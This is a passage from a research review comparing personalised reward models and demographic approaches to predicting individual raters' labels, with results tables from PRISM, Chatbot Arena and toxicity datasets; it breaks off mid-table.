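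A ten-point gain is surprisingly large for so little data. By the formula above, four comparisons leave a standard error of at least 1.0 even if each rater has a single weight. When Lee and colleagues ran LoRe on PRISM with about ten comparisons per new rater, it scored 59.7%, slightly below the pooled model's 60.2%. They trained a much smaller language model end to end and built their test pairs differently, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but the size of LoRe's advantage depends on the set-up.

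Bose and colleagues found that accuracy rose as new raters supplied more comparisons, which suggests that at least part of the gain was specific to the rater. Giving each rater somebody else's weights would help show how large that part is. People are also hard to separate from topics in PRISM, because participants wrote their own prompts and a rater's weights may partly reflect what that person asked about.

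### Prototypes, meta-learning and pseudo-labels

Three systems from 2026 are designed to extract more information from each rater's few labels. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model that generates its reasoning before it scores a response. From three of a rater's past choices, the model writes a description of the person and a weighted list of criteria suited to the current prompt, then scores the candidate responses against that list. The same person can therefore get different criteria for a music recommendation and a moral question, whereas a factorised model uses the same weights for both.

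P-GenRM also sorts raters into 50 clusters, each with a learned centre called a prototype. For a new question, it finds the raters in the nearest cluster who are most similar to the current rater and scores the responses by their preferences too. The final score is the average over several runs with the rater's own preferences plus the average over the similar raters.

On PRISM, one run with the rater's own preferences was right 65.3% of the time, against 63.3% for a pooled reward model of the same size. Averaging 16 such runs gave 66.7%, and adding eight similar raters raised this to 68.1%. But 32 runs without similar raters gave 67.7%, so the similar raters mostly seem to save computation. Using only the eight similar raters gave 57.7%, well below the pooled model. Combining 16 runs with 16 similar raters gave 64.6%, worse than the 16 runs alone, as can happen with a prior that is too strong.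 The likely cause is that the extra eight raters were less similar, since the formula weights the rater's own average and the similar raters' average equally, however many raters contribute.

On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots, P-GenRM scored 59.8% with one past choice, 64.6% with two and 72.7% with three. A fourth choice brought no further improvement. The pooled model scored 67.2%, so personalising with only one or two choices was worse than not personalising.

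*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses meta-learning, which trains a model to be easy to adapt. In an inner loop, the model starts from shared parameters and takes a few training steps on some of one rater's comparisons. An outer loop then tests the adapted model on that rater's other comparisons and changes the shared parameters so that the next adaptation works better. A new rater's model starts from the same shared parameters and can't move far from them in only a few steps, so they act much like the mean of a prior.

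*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses LoRe's architecture and adds pseudo-labels, which the model itself assigns to responses from a large pool with no labels or rater IDs. The model first learns from a rater's real comparisons. It then fits a curve that converts that rater's scores into the probability that the rater would choose a response. Responses with a high or low enough probability become extra training examples for that rater, and the model trains again from scratch on both the real labels and the pseudo-labels.

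Pairwise training fixes only the difference between two responses' scores. A model might score the better and worse responses to one prompt 101 and 100, and those to another prompt 1 and 0. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but no single threshold can separate good responses from bad, because the worse response to the first prompt outscores the better response to the second. PerSPL therefore penalises the squared average of each pair's scores, which pulls that average towards zero. Without this penalty, pseudo-labels lowered accuracy for raters seen in training by 2.9 to 6.5 points.

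With the penalty in place, pseudo-labels raised accuracy for those raters by 0.5 to 1.8 points. For new raters on the Reddit summaries in TL;DR, adding both the penalty and pseudo-labels raised accuracy by only 0.4 to 0.7 points. This makes sense because the unlabelled pool contains no information about any particular rater. Pseudo-labels can help the model make better use of a rater's answers, but they can also repeat its mistakes about that rater.

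The table compares each method's accuracy with that of the pooled model from the same experiment. The figures for LoRe, meta-learning and PerSPL are for raters who were not in the training data.

| Method | Dataset | Comparisons per rater | Pooled model | Personalised model | Gain | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Real raters** | | | | | | |
| LoRe | PRISM | about 4 | 61.0 | 71.0 | +10.0 | Bose and colleagues |
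| LoRe | PRISM | about 10 | 60.2 | 59.7 | −0.5 | Lee and colleagues |
| P-GenRM, one run | PRISM | 3 | 63.3 | 65.3 | +2.0 | Zhang and colleagues |
| P-GenRM, one run | Chatbot Arena | 3 | 67.2 | 72.7 | +5.5 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Meta-learning | TL;DR | 50 | 65.2 | 69.6 | +4.4 | Xu, Wei and colleagues |
| PerSPL | TL;DR | 50 | 65.2 | 70.3 | +5.1 | Xu, Wei and colleagues |
| Meta-learning | Chatbot Arena | 12 | 78.1 | 77.2 | −0.9 | Xu, Wei and colleagues |
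| PerSPL | Chatbot Arena | 12 | 78.1 | 81.0 | +2.9 | Xu, Wei and colleagues |
| **Simulated raters** | | | | | | |
| LoRe | PersonalLLM, most varied | 9 | 86.4 | 93.3 | +6.9 | Bose and colleagues |
| Meta-learning | PersonalLLM, least varied | 9 | 89.0 | 92.0 | +3.0 | Xu, Wei and colleagues |
| PerSPL | PersonalLLM, least varied | 9 | 89.0 | 95.5 | +6.5 | Xu, Wei and colleagues |
| Meta-learning | HelpSteer2 | 10 | 63.2 | 70.9 | +7.7 | Xu, Wei and colleagues |
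| PerSPL | HelpSteer2 | 10 | 63.2 | 71.2 | +8.0 | Xu, Wei and colleagues |

Apart from LoRe's result on PRISM, the gains for real raters are at most 5.5 points, and two are negative. Some of the gains might also be smaller with ordinary raters. P-GenRM's versions of PRISM and Chatbot Arena come from a benchmark whose creators selected people with highly personal preferences. PerSPL's Chatbot Arena test has only 38 raters, all unusually active.

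PerSPL's settings fit the standard-error calculation well. On both datasets with real raters, it used two shared scoring functions with weights that sum to 1, so a single number described each rater. Fifty comparisons, or even twelve, can provide useful information about one number. But that number only places the rater on a line between two scoring rules, so it can capture little of what is particular to their knowledge or experience.

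The pooled models in the PerSPL experiments were also weak baselines. They used features from Skywork V2, an existing reward model that scored 64.6% on TL;DR with no further training, about the same as the pooled model. On HelpSteer2, where simulated raters weigh human ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity, Skywork V2 scored 67.4% and pooled training lowered that to 63.2%. Roughly half of PerSPL's eight-point gain there only recovers the accuracy that pooled training lost.

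## Conflicting results on demographics from one toxicity dataset

When a rater has given few or no labels, demographic attributes might make up for some of the missing information. Four studies tested this on the toxicity dataset used in jury learning and came to different conclusions.

### The toxicity data

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) describe the dataset in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. They gathered 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan and recruited 17,280 people in the United States to rate them. Each person rated at least 20 comments, and five people rated each comment. That makes about 538,000 ratings, or 31 per person on average, so some people must have done the task more than once. A survey recorded the raters' age, gender, race, education, politics, sexual orientation, parental status and religiousness, as well as their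 experience of toxic comments and their views on technology.

The team oversampled comments that people tend to disagree about, and all five raters gave the same rating on only 15% of them. Demographics account for some of the disagreement. Other traits being equal, raters who considered religion very important had 1.84 times the odds of calling a random comment at least moderately toxic, compared with raters who considered it unimportant. LGBTQ+ raters had 1.64 times the odds of other raters, while gender made no significant difference. If a rater who considers religion unimportant has a 30% chance of calling a comment toxic, an otherwise similar rater who considers it very important has a 44% chance. These are average differences, so they leave much uncertainty about how any one person will rate a comment.

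Kumar and colleagues also adjusted Google's Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, to predict which comments a rater would want filtered out. A single cut-off for everybody gave an accuracy of 0.37. Separate cut-offs for demographic groups gave 0.36 to 0.44, and a separate one for each person gave 0.68. The shared cut-off was a very weak baseline, so the jump to 0.68 is not strong evidence for personal tuning. Only 35% of the comments the shared cut-off flagged were ones the rater wanted removed, which is about what flagging nearly everything would give. A filter that removed nothing would have been right roughly 65% of the time. The team also seems to have chosen and tested each personal cut-off on the same 20 or so ratings.

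Five ratings are often too few to explain the split on a particular comment. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) took comments from this dataset and looked for any group of three or more raters whose ratings clustered around a single point on the scale. For some comments, no such group exists. If the five ratings are 0, 0, 2, 4 and 4, for instance, any three of them have a gap between ratings. They estimate that 20 raters per comment would be enough to trace disagreement to groups fairly reliably. Even with five ratings per comment, a model can still learn group patterns that recur across thousands of comments.

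### Four different answers

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues gave 5,002 of these raters each a separate output head and inserted a layer for each demographic group between the language model and the heads. A comment rated by a 30-year-old, for example, passes through the layer for ages 25 to 34 and then through that person's head. Each model used one attribute: gender, age, education or sexual orientation.

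A group layer adds 590,592 parameters, which might improve predictions regardless of what the groups represent. The team therefore trained a control model that kept the group sizes but assigned raters to groups at random. The real groups brought no significant gain over either heads alone or the random groups.

*When the Majority is Wrong* reports a clear benefit from demographics. Its model, based on RoBERTa-base, takes a written description of the rater followed by the comment. The mean absolute error was 0.88 with the comment alone, 0.79 with either demographics or survey answers added, and 0.69 with both. Adding only a rater ID to the comment raised the error to 0.92.

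In *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024) replaced the raters' true demographics with guesses that a separate model made from survey answers. The guesses worked about as well as the true demographics in three of their four rating models.

In April 2026, Zhang and Çöltekin combined all of a rater's attributes, and their approach clearly outperformed separate heads on this dataset. On a second dataset, about hate speech, it had an F1 of 0.725, compared with 0.608 for separate heads.

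| Study | Model with demographics | Comparison model | Measure | With demographics | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orlikowski and colleagues | Heads and gender layers | Heads alone | Macro F1, female raters | 62.25 | 62.23 |
| Orlikowski and colleagues | Heads and gender layers | Heads and shuffled groups | Macro F1, female raters | 62.25 | 62.41 |
| *When the Majority is Wrong* | Text and demographics | Text alone | Error (lower is better) | 0.79 | 0.88 |
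| Jaggi and colleagues | True demographics, survey answers and past ratings | The same with guessed demographics | Error, Mistral model | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Zhang and Çöltekin | Text and combined attributes | Heads alone | F1 for "toxic" | 0.645 | 0.543 |

### Different baselines

Part of the conflict comes from the different baselines. The improvement from 0.88 to 0.79 is relative to a model that uses only the text. Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether demographic groups improve a model that already learns from each person's labels. Both results can be true, because a group average becomes redundant when the model has better evidence about the individual.

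Jaggi and colleagues found both effects in the same models. They prompted two language models, Mistral and GPT-3.5, and trained small networks on text embeddings from two OpenAI models. The table gives the mean absolute error of each.

| Information given with the comment | Mistral | GPT-3.5 | Small embedding model | Large embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
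| Demographics | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Past ratings | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Past ratings, demographics | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Past ratings, survey | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Past ratings, survey, guessed demographics | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Past ratings, survey, true demographics | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

Demographics lowered the error in all four models when the only other input was the comment. When the models also had the rater's past ratings, demographics raised the error in all four, by 0.02 or 0.03. In principle extra information can't hurt, so these increases must come from how the models used it. Small improvements may also come from how the models used the information. The one large improvement from true demographics, a drop in error from 0.69 to 0.61, starts from an anomalous figure, since adding the survey to past ratings had made that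 model worse.

The guessed demographics can't contain anything new about a rater, because the system computed them from information it already had. Many were also wrong. The guesses about LGBTQ+ status were right 38% of the time, while always choosing the more common answer would have been right 81% of the time. In three models, guessed and true demographics performed almost equally well, which therefore suggests that even the true ones added little to survey answers and past ratings. This doesn't hold for the strongest model, where the true demographics did better than the guesses by 0.05.

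Separate heads are a poor substitute for knowing the individual rater, which complicates both studies that used them. Orlikowski and colleagues' heads had about 17 training labels each, estimated from the average number of labels and the size of the training set. Zhang and Çöltekin attribute their heads' poor scores to a shortage of labels, often 20 or fewer per rater. They think the same shortage explains why Orlikowski and colleagues found no benefit from demographics.

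At first sight that seems backwards. Raters with few labels of their own ought to gain the most from a layer that learns from their whole group. But the layer's position limits what it can do. Let $h$ be the features of the text, $G$ and $c$ the weights and constants of the group layer, and $W$ and $b$ those of one rater's head. Since both layers are linear,

$$W(Gh + c) + b = (WG)h + (Wc + b)$$

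The right-hand side has the form of an ordinary head, so the group layer doesn't let a head compute anything new. It can only help members of a group learn from each other's labels, and whatever they learn still has to pass through $W$, which is trained on only one person's labels. If a group is stricter than average, the layer can't directly raise its members' toxicity scores, because each member's head must learn to turn the group's constants $c$ into a higher score. Zhang and Çöltekin's explanation is therefore plausible, and the null result is weaker evidence about demographics than about this way of adding them.

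Their own large gain is open to a similar objection, because its size depends heavily on which language model turns the comments into features. Their main results use Sentence-BERT, but they also tried BERT and RoBERTa. The table gives the F1 of a text-only model trained on majority votes and of their best demographic model.

| Language model | Toxicity, text only | Toxicity, with demographics | Hate speech, text only | Hate speech, with demographics |
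|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 0.486 | 0.645 | 0.415 | 0.725 |
| BERT | 0.593 | 0.629 | 0.698 | 0.708 |
| RoBERTa | 0.613 | 0.645 | 0.702 | 0.710 |

Replacing Sentence-BERT with RoBERTa reduces the gain over text alone from 0.159 to 0.032 on toxicity and from 0.310 to 0.008 on hate speech. The 0.008 gain is well within the variation between training runs. Most of the apparent benefit arose because the text-only model did unusually badly with Sentence-BERT.

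The F1 here also counts only the "toxic" class. By the published label counts, a model that called every comment toxic would score about 0.62 on the toxicity data, which is higher than the heads' score and close to the best demographic model's. When the heads predicted "toxic", they were right 61% of the time, close to the demographic model's 63%, but they found only 49% of the toxic labels, compared with its 67%. A lower cut-off for calling a comment toxic might have closed some of that gap, but probably not all of it, because Zhang and Çöltekin's demographic models also did better when compared across all cut-offs.

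### Single and combined attributes

Zhang and Çöltekin's second explanation for the conflict is that Orlikowski and colleagues looked at one attribute at a time, and a combination may capture experiences that no single attribute does. Orlikowski and colleagues had already raised this possibility, with the example that being a man can mean different things depending on a person's education. But Zhang and Çöltekin didn't train any models on single attributes, so their experiment can't show that combining attributes made the difference.

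*When the Majority is Wrong* provides the missing comparison by testing demographic attributes both separately and together. No single attribute improved on the error of 0.88 for text alone. Race equalled it, religion gave 0.92, age gave 0.98, and gender, education, politics and LGBTQ+ status each gave 1.0. All of them together gave 0.79, which favours combining attributes. However, a model could ignore an unhelpful attribute and stay near 0.88, so an error of 1.0 points to some problem in training. If training can shift the error by 0.12, the 0.09 gain from combining attributes is weaker evidence that combining them helps.

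A test without training suggests the opposite. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) asked five open language models how a person with given demographics would rate each comment, trying all 255 combinations of eight attributes. Four models agreed best with the human ratings when the prompt included one to three attributes, and the fifth did best with none. Including LGBTQ+ status and politics raised Mistral's agreement from 0.276 to 0.323, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

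Selection explains some of this. The best result with three attributes is the best of 56 combinations, whereas only one combination contains all eight, so the three-attribute result had more chances to score well by luck. But there are also 56 combinations of five attributes, and the best of those still did worse than the best smaller set, so adding attributes apparently does make these models' predictions worse. That needn't contradict the gains from combined attributes in trained models, because those models can learn from the ratings how attributes interact, while a prompted model has to rely on associations it learned elsewhere.

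Demographics may also be weak predictors of people's labels. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) used linear regression to predict labels from demographics and similar personal variables, which explained less than 10% of the variance on many tasks. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues gave their models four attributes at once, and these helped much less than IDs. They conclude that the weak results for demographics aren't explained by a lack of detail in the profiles, but leave open how much depends on the dataset and the model's design.

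### Profiles that nearly identify the rater

The ID results in *When the Majority is Wrong* conflict with nearly all other results on this dataset. IDs made predictions worse in that paper but produced most of the improvement in jury learning. *When the Majority is Wrong* used substitute IDs because its copy of the data didn't link each person's ratings. It assigned a code to every distinct set of survey and demographic answers, and fewer than 9% of these sets belonged to more than one rater.

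Each code corresponds to exactly one set of answers, and vice versa, so the two provide the same information about the rater. Yet the error was 0.92 with the code and 0.69 with the answers written out. The difference must come from the form of the input. RoBERTa-base can relate the words "very important" in one profile to the same words in thousands of others, but it has to learn what each code means from one person's labels.

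The paper gives much the same explanation and supports it by comparing its model with jury learning. With demographics alone, its model did slightly better than jury learning without IDs (0.77 against 0.81, where lower is better). With IDs added, it did much worse than the full jury model, which learns a vector for each rater (0.80 against 0.61). Putting an ID in front of the text also failed for Deng and colleagues, but it can work with a bigger model and more labels per person. It worked for Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, whose Llama model was about 65 times the size of RoBERTa-base.

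Some people may also have counted as two raters. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues found raters in this dataset who had given conflicting answers about themselves, such as two different age groups. Anyone who took the survey twice and changed an answer would have received two codes.

If, as the 9% figure suggests, more than nine profiles in ten belong to a single person, a full profile nearly identifies its owner. The test and validation sets each contained 5,000 of the 107,620 comments. If the team chose these at random, a rater with 20 comments would have had about 18 in training, and hardly any rater in the test set would have been new. The model could therefore have learned how particular people rate by recognising their profiles. The paper doesn't test this inference, but if it is right, some of the improvement to 0.69 came from the profile text acting as a rater ID. Orlikowski, Pei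 and colleagues did test the idea on other datasets, and found that attributes mainly helped with raters whose profile was unique.

It can't explain everything, however. A model given just three facts about the rater (race, social media use and whether they think toxic posts are a problem) also had an error of 0.79. Each combination of answers covered 31 raters on average, but the spread was so uneven (a standard deviation of 142) that the average rater shared a combination with several hundred others, too many for the model to recognise individuals. The gain must have come mostly from something that people with the same answers had in common.

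### Raters in both training and test data

Zhang and Çöltekin split their data by comment, so a rater can appear in both halves. They give the number of raters in each half and in the whole dataset. Adding the counts for the two halves and subtracting the total gives the number of raters who appear in both.

| Dataset | Raters in training | Raters in test | All raters | Raters in both | Share of test raters seen in training | Training labels per rater |
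|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 2,315 | 2,263 | 2,316 | 2,262 | nearly 100% | 10 |
| Toxicity | 3,517 | 2,656 | 4,408 | 1,765 | 66% | 7 |

The hate-speech experiment is therefore a seen-rater test, while the toxicity experiment mixes seen and unseen raters. The heads of the 891 unseen raters had no labels to learn from, so their predictions would have been more or less arbitrary, whereas the demographic model had usable information about these raters. This put the heads at a disadvantage on toxicity, but it probably isn't the main reason they did worse, because they trailed by slightly more on hate speech, where practically every head had some training. The last column fits Zhang and Çöltekin's own explanation better, since seven or ten labels are even fewer than the 20 they mention.

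The overlap also means that their demographic profiles could have served as IDs, particularly on hate speech. Combinations of eight or so attributes will often be rare among a few thousand raters, so a model could use a rare profile to recognise a rater and draw on all of that rater's training labels. A baseline with rater embeddings, which need fewer labels than heads do, would show how much this matters. Zhang and Çöltekin didn't include one, and jury learning's ablation didn't include IDs without groups. So these experiments don't show whether demographics add anything on this dataset once a model can adequately represent individual raters.

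## Predicting raters the model has never seen

Testing a model on new raters shows whether it has learned anything general from demographic profiles, because it can't use a profile to recognise someone from its training data. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski and colleagues tested models on both new and seen raters, using five datasets with a total of 147,648 labels from 2,614 raters on 21,632 texts.

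### Seen and new raters on five tasks

The raters judged how intimate a tweet was, how offensive a Reddit comment was, how polite an email was, whether a conversation with a chatbot was safe, and how positive or negative a text was. The safety task had three possible answers, and the other tasks used five-point scales.

| Task | Texts | Raters | Training labels per rater (seen-rater test) | New raters (unseen-rater test) |
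|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy | 1,993 | 261 | 34 | 53 |
| Offensiveness | 1,500 | 262 | 35 | 53 |
| Politeness | 3,718 | 506 | 35 | 102 |
| Safety | 350 | 123 | 244 | 25 |
| Sentiment | 14,071 | 1,481 | 29 | 297 |

The total of 2,614 includes only the 104 safety raters who passed the dataset's quality filter, but the experiments seem to have used all 123.

Orlikowski and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to predict the rating a particular person gave a text. One version received only the text. The others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both. The team trained each version 30 times with different random seeds.

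In the seen-rater test, attributes raised macro F1 slightly on all five tasks, and IDs raised it much more. Adding attributes to IDs made no substantial difference. Even the best scores were modest. The paper charts macro F1 between roughly 0.2 and 0.5, and random guessing on a five-point scale would give at most about 0.2.

In the unseen-rater test, all versions scored almost the same on every task. That was inevitable for IDs, but attributes could have helped, as they had with seen raters.

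Most of the texts in this test were also in the training data, with other people's ratings. For example, the offensiveness model was trained on all 1,500 comments and tested on 1,274 of them. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) also lets the same texts appear in training and test data when it splits by rater. The text-only model could therefore already learn how people in general rated these comments, and a profile only had to account for how a new person would differ. But the groups of new raters were small, particularly the 25 on safety. Training a model 30 times doesn't reduce the luck in which 25 people it is tested on, so the test could easily miss a small effect.

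### Profiles that belong to one person

To find out why attributes helped only with seen raters, Orlikowski and colleagues compared seen raters whose combination of attributes was unique with those who had the most common combinations. For offensiveness, the five most common profiles covered 48 people, including 17 white women in their fifties with a college degree. A similar number of raters had unique profiles, including a Black man in his sixties with a college degree. Attributes helped most for raters with unique profiles and brought no consistent or substantial gain for those with common ones.

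A model that had learned how groups rate should show the opposite pattern. The 17 women supplied around 600 training labels between them and the man about 35, so anything the women had in common should have been much easier to learn. But the man's profile helps the model in a different way, by identifying him as surely as an ID would.

Gains could be larger for unique profiles even if attributes carried general information. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that people with rare profiles may have had experiences that affect their labels more. The common profiles are also overwhelmingly white on four of the five tasks. A text-only model learns mostly from those raters' labels, so its predictions may already suit them and leave less for attributes to correct. But if attributes carried general information, some of the gain should have carried over to new raters, and hardly any did, so the two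 results together are much stronger evidence than either alone.

A more direct check would be to swap profiles between raters before training, so that each rater keeps the same false profile throughout. If the gains for unique profiles remained after the swap, the profiles' content couldn't have caused them.

In the same experiments, rater IDs helped most on texts that raters disagreed about. Orlikowski and colleagues divided the texts in the seen-rater test into more and less disputed halves, then measured how far the predicted ratings would have to move along the scale to match the real ones. If two people rate a comment 1 and 5 and a model predicts 3 for both, the average distance is 2. IDs reduced this distance much less on texts that most raters agreed about, where there is little individual variation to predict. On every task except offensiveness, the model with IDs matched the ratings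 of disputed texts almost as well as those of the rest.

### Rater embeddings and new people

Deng and colleagues had already tested rater embeddings on new people in 2023. They trained BERT-base on 70% of the raters in each of five datasets and tested it on the other 30%. The table gives the percentage of labels predicted correctly.

| Dataset | Text only | Text + history embedding | Text + ID embedding | Text + both |
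|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiDomain Agreement | 74.9 | 73.6 | 73.9 | 74.2 |
| GoEmotions | 62.9 | 61.3 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Humor | 54.3 | 53.2 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| CommitmentBank | 40.8 | 40.8 | 40.3 | 40.3 |
| Sentiment Analysis | 43.9 | 37.0 | 40.8 | 37.9 |

The embeddings never gave a meaningful gain for new raters. Deng and colleagues describe the losses on the first four datasets as minimal, which seems fair. But on Sentiment Analysis, the history embedding lowered the score by seven points for new raters, after raising it by nearly 16 for seen ones. Deng and colleagues attribute this drop to the difficulty of learning group tendencies for unknown raters. Another likely reason is that the model learned in training to rely on the embedding for information about how each person uses the scale, which a new rater's embedding doesn't supply. A system that will be used with new raters therefore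 needs a way to predict from the text alone.

### A small gain on hate speech

Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, did find a gain for new raters. They used a hate-speech dataset with 11,143 raters and tested on raters and comments absent from training, which is harder than testing new raters on comments used in training.

Their model first scores a comment from its text alone, giving $z_{\text{text}}$, and then adds a correction $r$ based on the text and the rater's attributes:

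$$z = z_{\text{text}} + \alpha r, \qquad \alpha = \sigma\left(\frac{u - \tau}{T}\right)$$

Here $u$ is the entropy of the text-only prediction, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The threshold $\tau$ sets how uncertain the text-only model must be before attributes have much influence, and $T$ sets how gradually that influence grows. Attributes therefore have little effect on a comment when its text-only prediction has low entropy.

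The scores below are AUC multiplied by 100. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen "hateful" label above a randomly chosen "not hateful" one. The first row shows the corrected model, which is built on BERTweet. The other two models received the attributes as part of the text.

| Model | Text only | With attributes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet with correction | 87.07 | 87.39 | +0.32 |
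| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 87.05 | 87.54 | +0.49 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, fine-tuned | 85.50 | 86.10 | +0.60 |

These gains are tiny, but another test suggests that the attributes carry some information. For pairs of raters who disagreed about the same comment, Cai and Zafarani checked whether the model gave a higher probability of "hateful" to the person who chose that label. A model that sees only the text can't distinguish the two raters. The corrected model did better with real attributes than with shuffled ones, and for new raters this advantage can't come from recognising individuals.

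On a second dataset, the Reddit comments that Orlikowski and colleagues used for offensiveness, the correction raised BERTweet's AUC by 4.16 points. Cai and Zafarani held out comments but not raters, so the model had already seen the raters. They attribute the larger gain to the small number of training comments and the high level of disagreement. The gain would also be larger if the model used the profiles to identify individual raters, and Orlikowski and colleagues included this dataset when they compared unique and common profiles.

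Cai and Zafarani also split the hate-speech data at random 1,400 times to see when attributes help. Attributes helped most when raters largely agreed about the training comments and disagreed about the test comments. On one such split, attributes raised one model's AUC from 64.7 to 66.0, while shuffled attributes lowered it slightly. But a different model scored 78.0 on that split from text alone, and attributes added only 0.2 points. As with Zhang and Çöltekin's results for different language models, attributes helped most where the text-only model was weak.

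The gains that Xu and colleagues reported for DEM-MoE are weaker evidence of how well it predicts new raters, because in four of their five datasets, 85% to 92% of raters appeared in both the training and test data.

### Larger models and raters outside the United States

A larger model might know enough about social groups to predict a new person's ratings without training on anyone's labels. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on the intimacy, offensiveness and politeness data. They prompted each model with and without a demographic profile and compared its predicted ratings with those of people who fitted the profile. They scored the similarity of the two distributions from 0, when they lie at opposite ends of the rating scale, to 1, when they match exactly.

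Without a profile, the models tended to match white, college-educated raters best. Adding a profile had almost no average effect on instruction-tuned models, which have extra training to follow requests, though the effect differed between groups. Asking these models to answer as a Black rater made them fit Black raters' judgments worse, by 0.033 overall and 0.074 on offensiveness. Larger models fit people's ratings better in general, but they gained no more from the profiles than smaller models did.

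Profiles helped ten of the eleven base models, which lack the extra training, but that isn't good evidence that base models know how groups differ. Occhipinti and colleagues found that profiles tend to push ratings in the same direction whichever group they name. Base models rated comments as more offensive than people did, and most profiles happened to lower those ratings. On politeness, the models' ratings averaged 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, while people's averaged 0.58. Adding profiles raised the models' average and improved the fit, even though only five of the eleven profiles moved ratings in the direction the group actually differed.

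The real differences between groups were small. The largest was on offensiveness, where Black raters scored comments 0.052 above the overall average, or about 0.2 points on the five-point scale. A shift that small seldom changes which rating is most likely, and macro F1 counts only the most likely rating. Orlikowski and colleagues' unseen-rater test could therefore have shown almost no gain even if their model had learned this difference perfectly. AUC can reflect smaller shifts, which may be one reason Cai and Zafarani found a gain.

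All the raters in *Beyond Demographics* were from the United States, and those in the sentiment data were all over 50, which limits what age could explain. The profiles had only four attributes. Orlikowski and colleagues found the same pattern with another model, Mistral 7B, but they tested it on only two tasks and only with raters it had seen in training.

There is little evidence from other countries. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compares language models' labelling patterns with those of raters from several world regions. When the researchers derived the models' patterns from three other datasets, the models most resembled women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and least resembled men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa. A model's default judgments may suit some regions better than others, but the comparison doesn't test whether telling a model where a new rater lives would improve its predictions.

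### Attributes as a first guess

A group's average may still be a useful first guess about a new rater. A system can centre a prior, like the one for reward weights, on that average instead of everyone's, a method that Xu and Jurgens call partial pooling. As the new rater provides more labels, they gradually outweigh the group's average.

Suppose raters differ only in strictness, with a standard deviation of half a point, and each label also varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point. If attributes explain a share $\rho$ of the variance in strictness, the typical error in a person's estimated strictness after $n$ labels is

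$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{0.25(1-\rho)} + n}}$$

| Labels from the new rater | Attributes explain nothing | Attributes explain 10% | Attributes explain 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

Attributes that explain 10% of the variance are less informative than one label from the person, and attributes that explain half are as informative as four. The smaller share seems more realistic for broad tasks. If two equally large groups had averages that differed by 0.2 points, group membership would explain only 4% of the variance in this example. So if a new rater can label even a few texts, those labels will usually be more informative than the rater's age and race.

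The case for using rater attributes is strongest when a text is about the rater's own group. Orlikowski and colleagues cite earlier studies in which demographic effects were clearest for such texts, such as LGBTQ raters' judgments of homophobic comments and the effect of race on judgments of anti-Black texts. Their own tasks used ordinary emails, tweets and comments, which are probably seldom about the rater's own group.

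A broad test could hide a large benefit. For example, 70% of a group's members might call a reclaimed slur harmless, compared with 30% of other people. If a test has equal numbers of raters from each, knowing a new rater's attributes can raise a model's accuracy on that label from 50% to 70%. But if only one comment in 50 contains such a slur, overall accuracy rises by just 0.4 points.

The studies of group-related content show that groups differ on average, but they don't show that attributes help predict a new member's label. Cai and Zafarani's results come closer, since their gains were concentrated on disputed comments and comments where the text-only model's predictions were uncertain. However, they didn't report separate results for comments about the rater's own group, which would be the most direct test.

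Even in the favourable example, the first guess is wrong for three in ten group members, so a system should let the person's own labels override it. The group average should also come from members' actual labels, because models can exaggerate group differences. In Occhipinti and colleagues' experiments, adding a Black rater's profile raised instruction-tuned models' offensiveness ratings by 0.080, about 1.5 times the real difference. Adding a woman's profile raised them by 0.039, although women's actual ratings were almost exactly average.

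## Demographics compared with attitudes, experiences and values

Facts about a rater's attitudes, experiences and values sometimes predict labels better than age and race do, but often not by much. They ought to predict better because they are more directly related to the rater's reasons, while age and race presumably affect a label indirectly, through what a person has come to know, feel or believe. Even a good predictor may reveal little about why the rater chose the label.

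### What commenters disclose about themselves

Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues looked for such facts in people's own writing in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*. Their raters were 13,000 users of a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The data contain 212,000 verdicts on 21,000 posts, and about 70% of the verdicts side with the poster. The same users had written 3.6 million other comments on the forum, which the researchers used as evidence about them.

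The team searched these comments for phrases that usually introduce personal information, such as "I work as" or "I believe", and sorted the matches into demographics, attitudes, experiences and relationships. For each new post, the system selected up to five of the commenter's comments from one category, choosing those most similar to the post. A language model turned these comments into an embedding, which the classifier used to predict the verdict. The test posts were new, but the commenters could also appear in the training data.

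| Information about the commenter | What it covers | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 67.0 | 56.0 |
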